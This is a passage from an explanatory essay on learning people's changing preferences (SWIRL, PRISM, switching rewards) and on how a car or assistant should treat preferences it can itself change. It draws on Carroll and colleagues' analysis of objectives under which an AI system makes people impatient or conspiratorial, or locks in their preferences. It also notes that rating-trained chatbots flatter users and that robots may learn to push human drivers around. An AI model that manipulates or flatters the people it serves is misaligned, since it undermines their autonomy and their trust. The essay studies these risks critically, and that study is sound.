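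Zhu and colleagues first tried this on a simulated agent that sets out for the far corner of a grid. Whenever it hits a barrier, it has a 30% chance of switching between heading for the corner and turning back. The method accurately estimated how likely the agent was to have given up at each time step. But the matrix contains no information about barriers, so the predicted chance of giving up is the same whether or not the agent has just hit one. For the same reason, a car that learned such a matrix could infer from a driver's choices that they had become impatient, but it couldn't predict that a cut-in would make impatience more likely.

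In the maze, the best version of Zhu and colleagues' method for the thirsty mice had two intentions, which they called "thirsty" and "tired". It predicted the mice's movements better than Ashwood and colleagues' method, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that sudden changes of intention describe such behaviour better than gradual ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two methods also calculate rewards differently. In the grid test, for example, Zhu and colleagues' method did better even when both methods had only one intention, and so no changes. Stronger evidence for their conclusion is that adding intentions considerably improved their method's predictions of the thirsty mice, whereas adding goal maps hardly helped Ashwood and colleagues' method.

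Another experiment shows why a change in the fitted reward may not mean that an animal wants something different. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the researchers switched which spout gave water once a mouse was choosing well. Zhu and colleagues' program found three intentions. In "exploitation", the mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't. In "exploration", they tended to switch spouts whether or not they had just received water. In "disengaged", they usually stayed after receiving water but chose at random after receiving none.

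The mice presumably wanted water in at least the first two cases, and had different ways of finding it. The program assigned a separate reward function to each case because it can represent a change in behaviour only as a change in reward. It could likewise assign a new reward function to a driver who gives way in order to take turns.

### Letting the situation trigger a switch

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let the probability of a switch depend on where the animal is as well as on its current mode:

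P(next mode | current mode, current place)

A mouse at the water port can therefore be more likely than a mouse far from it to start wanting something else. This is close to the general form of reward dynamics, which uses the last segment of driving instead of the animal's location. Ke and colleagues' method, SWIRL, also lets the reward itself depend on the last few places the animal visited.

They tested both additions on a simulated animal that tended to go home after drinking and to look for water after going home. Only the versions with place-dependent switching reliably identified which mode the animal was in at each moment. Recovering the rewards accurately also required the memory of the previous place, because the simulated port gave water only once per visit.

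SWIRL can use longer and more varied recordings than the timetable methods can. Ke and colleagues divided the maze data into 238 recordings of 500 moves and found three modes: seeking water, going home and exploring. In the exploring mode, a mouse arriving from elsewhere had a reward of 0.7 for reaching the water port. Once there, it had a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. This makes sense, since the mouse would have to wait up to 90 seconds for more water.

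Versions of the method without the extra memory or place-dependent switching often jumped rapidly between modes. In a model of a driver, such jumps could likewise be a sign that the reward function leaves out something that matters, such as an approaching exit.

SWIRL can handle only a short history. The maze has 127 places, so a memory of two places has 127² = 16,129 combinations, and a memory of three has over two million. Many of these can't occur, because a mouse can only move to a neighbouring place. Ke and colleagues found that memories of three and four places predicted the mice's behaviour even better than a memory of two. In traffic, however, each "place" would have to include the speeds and positions of several cars, so the number of combinations would grow much faster.

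### A network that keeps track of frustration

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, avoid listing every possible history. Their method, PRISM, uses a recurrent neural network, which goes through a recording one step at a time and updates an internal summary of everything up to that point. The researcher chooses the number of intentions. The program starts with arbitrary reward functions and repeats these steps:

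1. At each moment in a recording, the network gives every intention a weight, based on its summary of events. The weights add up to one.
2. The program multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed action under that intention's reward function, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the probability that each intention lay behind the action.
3. It trains the network to produce weights closer to these probabilities.
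4. It refits the reward function of each intention, counting each action in proportion to the probability of that intention.

Suppose a driver has just been cut off, and the network gives calm a weight of 0.27 and impatient a weight of 0.73. The driver then closes the gap, which a calm driver would do with probability 0.18 and an impatient driver with probability 0.82. Multiplying each weight by its probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.08 for calm and 0.92 for impatient. The choice therefore counts mainly as evidence about the impatient reward, and the network learns to give impatient more weight in similar circumstances.

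Sheng and colleagues prove that the program can carry out the third and fourth steps separately without approximation. It finds each reward function by solving a system of linear equations, and fitting the maze data takes about five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

PRISM has no matrix of switching probabilities. Once its network's inputs are known, the intention at one moment gives no further information about the intention at the next. The implemented version of reward dynamics has the same property, but its program considers only the last few seconds, whereas PRISM's network can in principle respond to a third rude merge differently from the first.

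The frustration gridworld is a test designed to require this kind of memory. A simulated agent heads for one corner of a grid, and a hidden counter goes up by one each time it meets a barrier. When the counter is at c, the agent switches between carrying on and turning back with probability 0.15c, up to 0.9, and a switch resets the counter to zero. With 1,024 recordings, PRISM predicted the agent's actions best, and its estimate of the probability that the agent would give up rose after repeated barriers.

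Zhu and colleagues' method, which has no counter, predicted actions almost as well as PRISM. Sheng and colleagues compared the learned rewards by measuring how far behaviour based on each one fell short under the true reward, so lower scores are better. PRISM scored 2.40 for carrying on and 5.60 for turning back, against 2.51 and 6.12 for Zhu and colleagues' method. A single static reward did better than both for carrying on, at 2.06, but worse for turning back, at 6.74.

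These differences are modest, perhaps because growing frustration is hard to distinguish from a constant risk of giving up. If frustration grows and the agent makes one random draw per barrier, 33% of agents are still heading for the corner after three barriers, compared with 34% if the chance of giving up is a constant 30% at each barrier. Telling the two apart would require measuring how the risk changes from the first barrier to the third.

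### How well PRISM predicted the mice

In the maze, PRISM with three intentions had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on recordings not used in training, and the two-place version of SWIRL had −0.73. If these are natural logarithms, PRISM typically gave the mice's actual moves a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%. PRISM with a single reward function scored −0.87, or about 42%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using several reward functions rather than one.

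There are two reasons to be cautious about the gap between PRISM and SWIRL. First, Sheng and colleagues did not compare PRISM with the three-place and four-place versions of SWIRL, which Ke and colleagues had found to be better. Second, the inputs to PRISM's network included the mouse's current action. If the test score used the resulting weights, the network could select an intention to fit an action it had already been given, which is easier than predicting the action. This might also help explain why, in another test, the score improved with every intention Sheng and colleagues added.

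The other test used recordings of people operating robot arms remotely. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. These are useful labels for the stages of a task, but the operator probably wanted the same object in the same final place throughout. As with the mice at the two spouts, several reward functions describe one goal.

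### Bringing in other agents

In the PRISM tests, the network's inputs were the demonstrator's own states and actions. But the method accepts any information available at the time, so a researcher could add whether another car had just cut in, how close it came and whether it signalled. SWIRL could also respond to other agents if its states included them, though its table of possible states would grow. Either extended method would be a natural alternative to reward dynamics.

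To find out whether other drivers' behavior matters, a researcher could fit PRISM with and without these extra inputs and compare the predictions for new drives. Both versions should exclude the current action from their inputs. The researcher could also shuffle the cut-ins between drives. If the model predicts just as well with the wrong cut-ins, it has not learned anything from the cut-ins.

A good model would need a lot of driving data. The maze data contains 119,000 moves. At one decision every five seconds, a driver would take about 165 hours to make that many decisions, or eight months at 40 minutes a day. Collecting this data would require no effort from the owner, unlike answering hundreds of hierarchical queries, but few of the decisions would involve another car trying to merge.

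Research on inverse reinforcement learning with several agents usually addresses a different problem, that one agent's best action depends on what the others do. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) estimates the value of each agent's actions by averaging over the likely actions of the others. An agent in such a model can brake when another driver cuts it off, but being cut off doesn't change its reward. Hausladen and colleagues did fit switching rewards to the behavior of interacting people, but they kept the switching probabilities fixed.

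### Acting while the preference changes

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, SWIRL and PRISM analyse complete recordings, so they suit studies of mice but not a car that must choose a manoeuvre at the next merge. Sheng and colleagues suggest adding switching probabilities to PRISM so that it can update its estimate during a recording. In preliminary tests, a version with these probabilities predicted actions about as well as the original, but its reward functions were harder to interpret.

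*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynamic Preference Inference, a method for problems with several objectives whose importance changes with circumstances. The program keeps an estimate of each objective's current weight, updates it from recent experience and chooses actions to suit. It learns to infer the weights and to act on them at the same time. In simulated queues, mazes and movement tasks where events changed the objectives partway through, the program did better than programs with fixed weights.

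The program uses a separate return for each objective as evidence about the weights. In a car, these returns might measure how much time the car lost in a merge and how close the other vehicle came. They wouldn't measure how much the owner minded, which the car would have to learn from the owner's choices or comments. The method is therefore better suited to adjusting a robot's priorities when a task changes than to discovering that a person has become impatient.

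Some robots model how a person's strategy changes without modeling their reward. The simplest such model of the two-mode driver would predict that they give way 70% of the time after an uneventful stretch and 35% after a cut-in. This kind of model can include other agents' behavior directly, and it works the same way whether the person's strategy changes because of anger, a new belief or a wish to teach someone a lesson.

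In more elaborate models, the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention earlier work in which a robot helps someone who is still learning which option is best. The results of that work are about how well the robot can help, and the robot does not explicitly learn the person's reward function.

A strategy model is enough for a car to predict whether the driver in the next lane will let it in. It is less suited to serving the car's owner, because it offers no guidance about a manoeuvre the owner has never had to consider. Copying an expert's turns through a city has the same weakness.

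### Comparison with reward dynamics

| Method | How the reward changes | Data in the main tests | Memory | Other agents' conduct as an input | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward dynamics | Jumps between modes after particular events | 600 to 2,000 hierarchical queries in simulation | The last segment, as implemented | Yes, through the features | Ten people, with no significant sign of switching |
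| Change detection (Hughes and colleagues) | Drift or jumps, cause unknown | Short windows of observed actions | The current belief | No | No, simulation only |
| Discounted preference bandits | Any change, if rare enough | Up to 390 comparisons in simulation | Fades at a rate set by γ | No | Nine people with a real arm, ten with a simulation |
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | Drift on a shared timetable | About 200 recordings | Time since the recording began | No | No, mice |
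| Fewest switches | Jumps on a shared timetable | Up to 8 million simulated recordings | Time since the recording began | No | No, simulation only |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | Jumps with fixed probabilities | About 200 recordings in the maze | The current intention | No | Mice at first, later people in public goods games |
| SWIRL | Jumps that depend on the mode and the place | 238 recordings of 500 moves | The current mode and the last few places | Possible, but not in the tests | No, mice |
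| PRISM | Jumps that depend on past events | The same 238 recordings | A learned summary of the recording so far | Possible, but not in the tests | Mice, and people operating robot arms |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | Changes with circumstances | Simulated experience with a return for each objective | Recent experience | Only through its effect on the returns | No, simulation only |

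## What a robot should aim for when it can change the preference

If one of these methods works, a car can learn how its passenger wants it to drive when they are calm and when they are impatient, and what moves them from one mood to the other. It still has to choose which preference to serve, and the choice is harder because the car's own driving affects the passenger's mood.

### Rewards that depend on what the robot does

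Researchers usually describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and one reward function that scores every step. To allow for changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward decision process, or DR-MDP. It adds a set of "cognitive states", written θ, which cover anything about the person that affects how they judge events. A mode such as calm or impatient is a simple example. Each θ has its own reward function, and a single rule governs both the world and the person:

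P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

Because this rule includes the robot's action, the robot can change the person as well as the traffic. The reward function for one cognitive state can also score steps that occur in another, so a calm passenger can have preferences about how the car should drive when they are furious.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which reward function the robot should use. If one policy is best under all of them, the robot can follow it without that decision.

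The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100, and he would not want to see them even if he came to believe them. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being left alone at −100 and being shown the theories at 100, and he would want to keep seeing them even if he stopped believing them. The best policy is never to show the theories under natural Bob's reward function and always to show them under the conspiracy theorist's, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

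Most people would side with natural Bob. But Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but after exercising she is glad she did, and wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired. It is much less obvious here that the original preference should take priority. A program given only the states, actions and scores cannot treat the two cases differently, because they are mathematically identical.

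Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description, such as one that includes whether the influence was deceptive, might distinguish the cases. But they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice.

### A passenger who becomes impatient

The same problem arises in a car. In this invented example, each step of a trip is either gentle or assertive, and the passenger scores it according to their mood:

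| Passenger's mood | Gentle driving | Assertive driving |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | +2 | −1 |
| Impatient | 0 | +3 |

An assertive step makes the passenger impatient in the next step, and a gentle one makes them calm. They start calm. Suppose the car scores each step by the passenger's mood at that step and maximises the total, an objective that Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The totals are:

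| Steps in the trip | Always gentle | Always assertive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 |

No mixture of gentle and assertive steps beats the better of these two plans. The first assertive step scores 3 points less than a gentle one, and each later one scores 1 point more, because an impatient passenger likes assertive driving more than a calm one likes gentle driving. So on a trip of five steps or more, the car makes its passenger impatient, even though nobody programmed it to and the calm passenger would object.

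Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person whose preference can change once and never change back. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a robot that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. The same reasoning applies to the passenger, even though the passenger can change back.

The passenger's choices don't determine how scores compare between moods, so we can't conclude from them that the impatient passenger is better off. If both impatient scores were 1 point lower, the passenger would still answer every comparison question the same way, but assertive driving over n steps would total −1 + 2(n − 1) = 2n − 3, which is always 3 less than gentle driving.

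Asking people for absolute scores may not help either. Natural Bob could exaggerate his dislike of conspiracy theories so that influencing him would never be worthwhile for the system. Bob as a conspiracy theorist could then exaggerate in the other direction. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the two versions of Bob could keep raising their scores forever.

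### Judging the whole trip by one mood

The car could instead score every step by the preference the passenger had at the start, an objective called initial reward. If the passenger starts out calm, every gentle step scores +2 and every assertive one scores −1, so the car always drives gently, however long the trip.

This works less well if the passenger gets in already impatient, because the car then drives assertively for the whole ride. Even if a phone call calms the passenger halfway through, the car's driving makes them impatient again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking the passenger again periodically may not solve this, because a passenger the car has kept impatient will ask it to keep driving assertively.

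Maximizing initial reward can also push someone away from the preference being served. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant encourages him to become one, and he ends up hating the life. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it considers only his earlier preference.

The remaining possibility is final reward, where the passenger scores the entire trip according to their mood after the last step. If the last step is assertive, the passenger ends up impatient and gives 3 points for every assertive step. A trip of three assertive steps scores 9, compared with 6 for three gentle ones. Even on a one-step trip, assertive driving scores 3 and gentle driving scores 2. The car therefore makes the passenger impatient to get a higher score.

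Some existing systems are trained in ways that resemble these objectives. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it can amount to initial reward. A car that used reward dynamics to plan several steps ahead, and scored each step with the weights of the mode expected at that step, would be using real-time reward.

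### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Several refer to inaction, meaning what would happen if the robot did nothing. For the passenger, gentle driving counts as inaction in the table.

| Objective | How it judges a plan | Five-step trip from a calm start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the preference at that step | Assertive | Favours making people easier to please |
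| Final reward | Every step by the preference at the end | Assertive | Ignores what the person wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Every step by the preference at the start | Gentle | Can lock that preference in |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preference the person would have had under inaction | Gentle | Cannot help the person improve on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the person's preferences must develop as they would under inaction | Gentle | May leave the robot little to do |
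| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by the current preference | Gentle | Misses later effects |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one preference chosen as correct | Gentle if the designer chooses the calm preference | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | The plan must be at least as good as inaction under every preference, with no such plan better for one preference and as good for the rest | Gentle | Often allows only inaction |

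Most of the objectives give the answer that seems right here, but whether it seems right depends on the story behind the scores. Suppose the "calm" passenger is actually afraid of motorways and wants the car to crawl along in the slow lane. Each stretch at normal speed makes them more confident, and confident passengers prefer normal speed. The scores are the same as before, so the objectives that stopped the car from changing the calm passenger's preference now keep this passenger afraid.

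The answer also depends on what counts as inaction, since a moving car always has to drive somehow. If the default were assertive driving, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD would both require assertive driving throughout. Under ParetoUD, this is because any gentle step would make the plan worse than the default, judged by the impatient preference. Natural shifts reward would choose one gentle step followed by four assertive ones. The manufacturer's choice of default would therefore decide what the car should aim for, which these objectives were meant to determine.

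A short planning horizon stops the car from creating impatience in the example, but it is not a complete solution either. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that can show news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more attention at first but leaves people disillusioned, and a system that plans only one step ahead keeps choosing it. A longer horizon would let the system account for the later disillusionment, but it would also give the system time to learn slower ways of influencing people and benefit from them.

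After applying the eight objectives to five small examples, Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their conclusion depends partly on their own judgement of which influence is undesirable, as they acknowledge. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. In the examples, the robot already knows all the person's possible reward functions and how they change, so better learning would not remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preference counts.

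### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, and propose limiting it rather than ruling it out. The robot would maximise its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several constraints, two of which matter most for the passenger.

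One criterion is reflective endorsement: the person should not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by the preference they have at the end. On its own, this has the same weakness as final reward, because a passenger whom the car has made impatient is satisfied with assertive driving.

The other is bounded influence, which could close this gap. It compares the person's expected preferences under the robot's policy with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the difference at any moment and the total over time. In the passenger example, suppose gentle driving is the baseline and the difference is 1 for every step that the passenger begins impatient. A total limit of 2 would then stop a car that maximises real-time reward from making the passenger impatient, because doing so loses the car 3 points at first and it could recover only 2 of them before reaching the limit.

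Because the measure uses expected preferences, it can understate rare but large effects. A policy that makes the passenger furious on one trip in ten produces an average difference of only 0.1 per step. A designer could help prevent such effects by also limiting the probability of a large change.

Kanwal and Tran also require that the robot not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. For example, a car could not make its passenger angrier by exaggerating how rudely other people drive. When the robot is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. The paper leaves the size of each limit, the distance measure and the baseline for others to decide, and it reports no experiments. The baseline might be a human tutor for a teaching program and minimal intervention for other systems. The proposal allows more than ParetoUD does, but it still depends on a default that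 somebody has to justify.

### Which changes deserve respect

Another approach is to ask how a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's moral judgements over time. An AI system should follow someone's later answer if it changed because they thought more carefully, but might ignore the change if they overlooked some of the information. A method that gives recent answers more weight cannot make this distinction. For example, a car using this method would give what a driver said just after being cut off more weight than what they said earlier.

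*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies conversations with chatbots, has a more detailed test. It counts a change of values as genuine learning if the user reflects on what the AI system said, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically their own. The passenger who overcomes a fear of motorways might pass this test. A passenger who becomes impatient because the car drives assertively would probably fail it, and so would one who becomes calm because the car drives gently, since neither has reflected on anything. If only reflective changes count, the way either mood came about gives the robot no reason to defer to it.

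This also affects how a manufacturer should measure success. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that when a system can shape what people want, their continued use of it does not show that they are better off. The stronger the influence, the more the paper would require disclosure, independent measures of well-being, and ways to contest or reverse the change. A high rating from an impatient passenger after an assertive trip would be weak evidence that the car had served them well.

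### Other drivers react too

A car also affects the people outside it. Suppose human drivers are aggressive at their next encounter with probability 0.8 if they have just met aggression, and 0.1 otherwise. These numbers are invented, and everyone meets other drivers at random. If a is the share of drivers who are aggressive, it settles where

a = 0.8a + 0.1(1 − a)

which gives a = 1/3. Now let half of all encounters be with robots. If they are always calm, a human driver meets aggression with probability a/2 instead of a, and the equation becomes

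a = 0.8(a/2) + 0.1(1 − a/2)

This gives a ≈ 0.15. Other kinds of robot have different effects:

| Robots in half of all encounters | Long-run share of aggressive human drivers |
|---|---|
| Always calm | 15% |
| Copy their owners' moods | 33% |
| Always aggressive | 69% |

The copying robots make no difference, because their owners become aggressive as often as other drivers do and the robots pass that aggression on. With calm robots, the share falls from 33% to 22% after each driver has had one encounter, and to 16% after three.

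The long-run share of aggressive drivers does not depend on how many there are at the start. *Traffic Games*, a simulation of freeway traffic, similarly found that cooperation developed in the same pattern whatever the initial share of cooperative drivers. In the Brisbane car-park experiment, drivers gave way more often after someone had let them in, which supports the idea that considerate driving can spread. But neither study measured the effect of calm robots.

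Calm robots might even increase aggression if people take advantage of them. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) suggests that people may become more aggressive when a car repeatedly merges in front of them, but may also drive aggressively around a car that always yields. In the traffic example, suppose that meeting a robot makes a driver aggressive with probability q instead of 0.1. The robots then reduce aggression only if q is below 1/3, the probability that meeting an average human driver leads to aggression. A robot that is calm but sometimes holds its place might do better than one that always yields.

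Some researchers want robots to influence other drivers on purpose. Sagheb and colleagues present a method in which the robot learns how its behaviour changes a person's strategy over many encounters, and uses this to increase its own reward. In one of their studies, 20 people drove a simulated car alongside an autonomous one for more than 25 encounters. The method influenced them more consistently than existing methods, which lose their effect as people adapt. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), an earlier paper from the project, found that a robot keeps more influence if it is less predictable. If the car's reward measures only its own progress, such a method could make it better at pushing in, and it would lose reward for annoying people only when they slowed it down.

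Technology can also change how people treat each other without anyone intending it. Shirado et al. had 150 pairs of people play the game of chicken with small remote-controlled cars and paid them more the sooner they arrived. When people steered manually and could send short messages such as "Thank you!", they took turns giving way in 24.7% of rounds. When the cars swerved automatically to avoid a crash, nobody took turns. The loss of turn-taking persisted after the researchers switched automatic swerving off, although only 15 pairs took part in that test. Automatic braking, by contrast, made people more likely to give way.

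*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 240 people. A more realistic setting encouraged reciprocity, but the effect of automatic steering outweighed it. The results show that a feature designed to protect the people in the car can make driving less cooperative. They don't show that people's preferences changed, because automatic steering also removed the penalty for refusing to give way.

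### Following the mood of the moment

The strongest reason to follow the current mood is respect for the person in the car. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant that refuses is enforcing an old decision against an adult who has changed her mind. A mood can also reflect new information. A passenger may want to go faster because they are about to miss a train, which they could not have known when they chose their settings.

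Under the myopic objective, a car chooses each step to suit the passenger's current mood and ignores later effects, so it follows the mood without planning to change it. This keeps a calm passenger calm. But if another car cuts in and makes the passenger impatient, their car drives assertively, which keeps them impatient for the rest of the trip. A single gentle step would calm them down, but the car never takes it because an impatient passenger scores a gentle step at 0 and an assertive step at 3.

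In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI systems trying to influence people, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. But a car cannot avoid influencing its passenger when any way of driving affects the passenger's mood. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) similarly points out that when a robot adapts to its user, the adaptation can itself change what the user wants. The designer can still avoid giving the car an incentive to produce one mood rather than another.

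### Following what the person endorses when calm

Alternatively, the owner could decide in advance how the car should behave when they are angry. A calm owner can weigh the few seconds gained by closing a gap against the risk and the effect on others. There is some evidence that people choose more cooperatively when deciding in advance. In a study reported by Verdict, 1,225 volunteers faced social dilemmas involving autonomous vehicles and cooperated more when programming a car than when driving themselves. The researchers attributed this to the short-term rewards of selfishness being less obvious when programming. The difference did not depend on anyone being angry, so it is more direct evidence for deciding in advance than for trusting the calm mood.

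An owner who is calm may not prefer gentle driving. One might say, "Hurry if I'm late, but don't shut people out because I'm annoyed." Another might want the car to follow their mood. To find this out, the program has to ask how the car should behave in each of the owner's moods, not just show a calm person ordinary pairs of videos. It should probably also avoid opening with a rude merge, which could make the owner impatient and change their answer. If the owner gives the same answer when angry, the ambiguity disappears. Carroll and colleagues say that their reward functions cannot directly express preferences about such changes, and suggest adding those preferences.

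This approach has the weaknesses of privileged reward. Someone has to decide that the calm mood should take priority, and the learning methods don't label which set of weights belongs to which mood. A calm person can also be badly informed or too timid, like the passenger who is afraid of motorways. The car should therefore let its owner revise the instructions, preferably some time after any provocation or any attempt by the car to please them. A short delay before a change takes effect would help when the owner is angry, but not when they urgently need to reach a hospital.

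### Limits from outside

Neither mood gives the owner authority over other people's safety. Existing cars already raise this problem in a simple form, because drivers can choose a driving style to suit their mood at the time. According to Electrek, Tesla's driver-assistance software gained a slow mode called Sloth and then one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing Hurry mode.

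When the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla about Mad Max, the regulator said that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws (Carrier Management, 2025). That answer doesn't work for a robotaxi passenger, who isn't driving. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, but it has not yet decided whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). A Belgian road-safety group found that Tesla's system broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels (Sinkewicz, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, 2026). These cases show that a legal limit protects people only if the car's software enforces it, although none of them involves learning moods.

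In the planning problem, a speed limit should be a constraint on which actions the car may take. If it were only a penalty in the reward function, a passenger's impatience could outweigh it. For example, a 5-point penalty would prevent speeding when the passenger gains 3 points from it, but not when the passenger gains 6.

Traffic law often doesn't settle whether a car may cut in, so to reduce aggression on the road, a regulator would have to set a minimum level of courtesy for all robots. This would also help with a dilemma that owners can't solve individually, because each owner saves time if their own car pushes in but benefits if other people's cars drive calmly.
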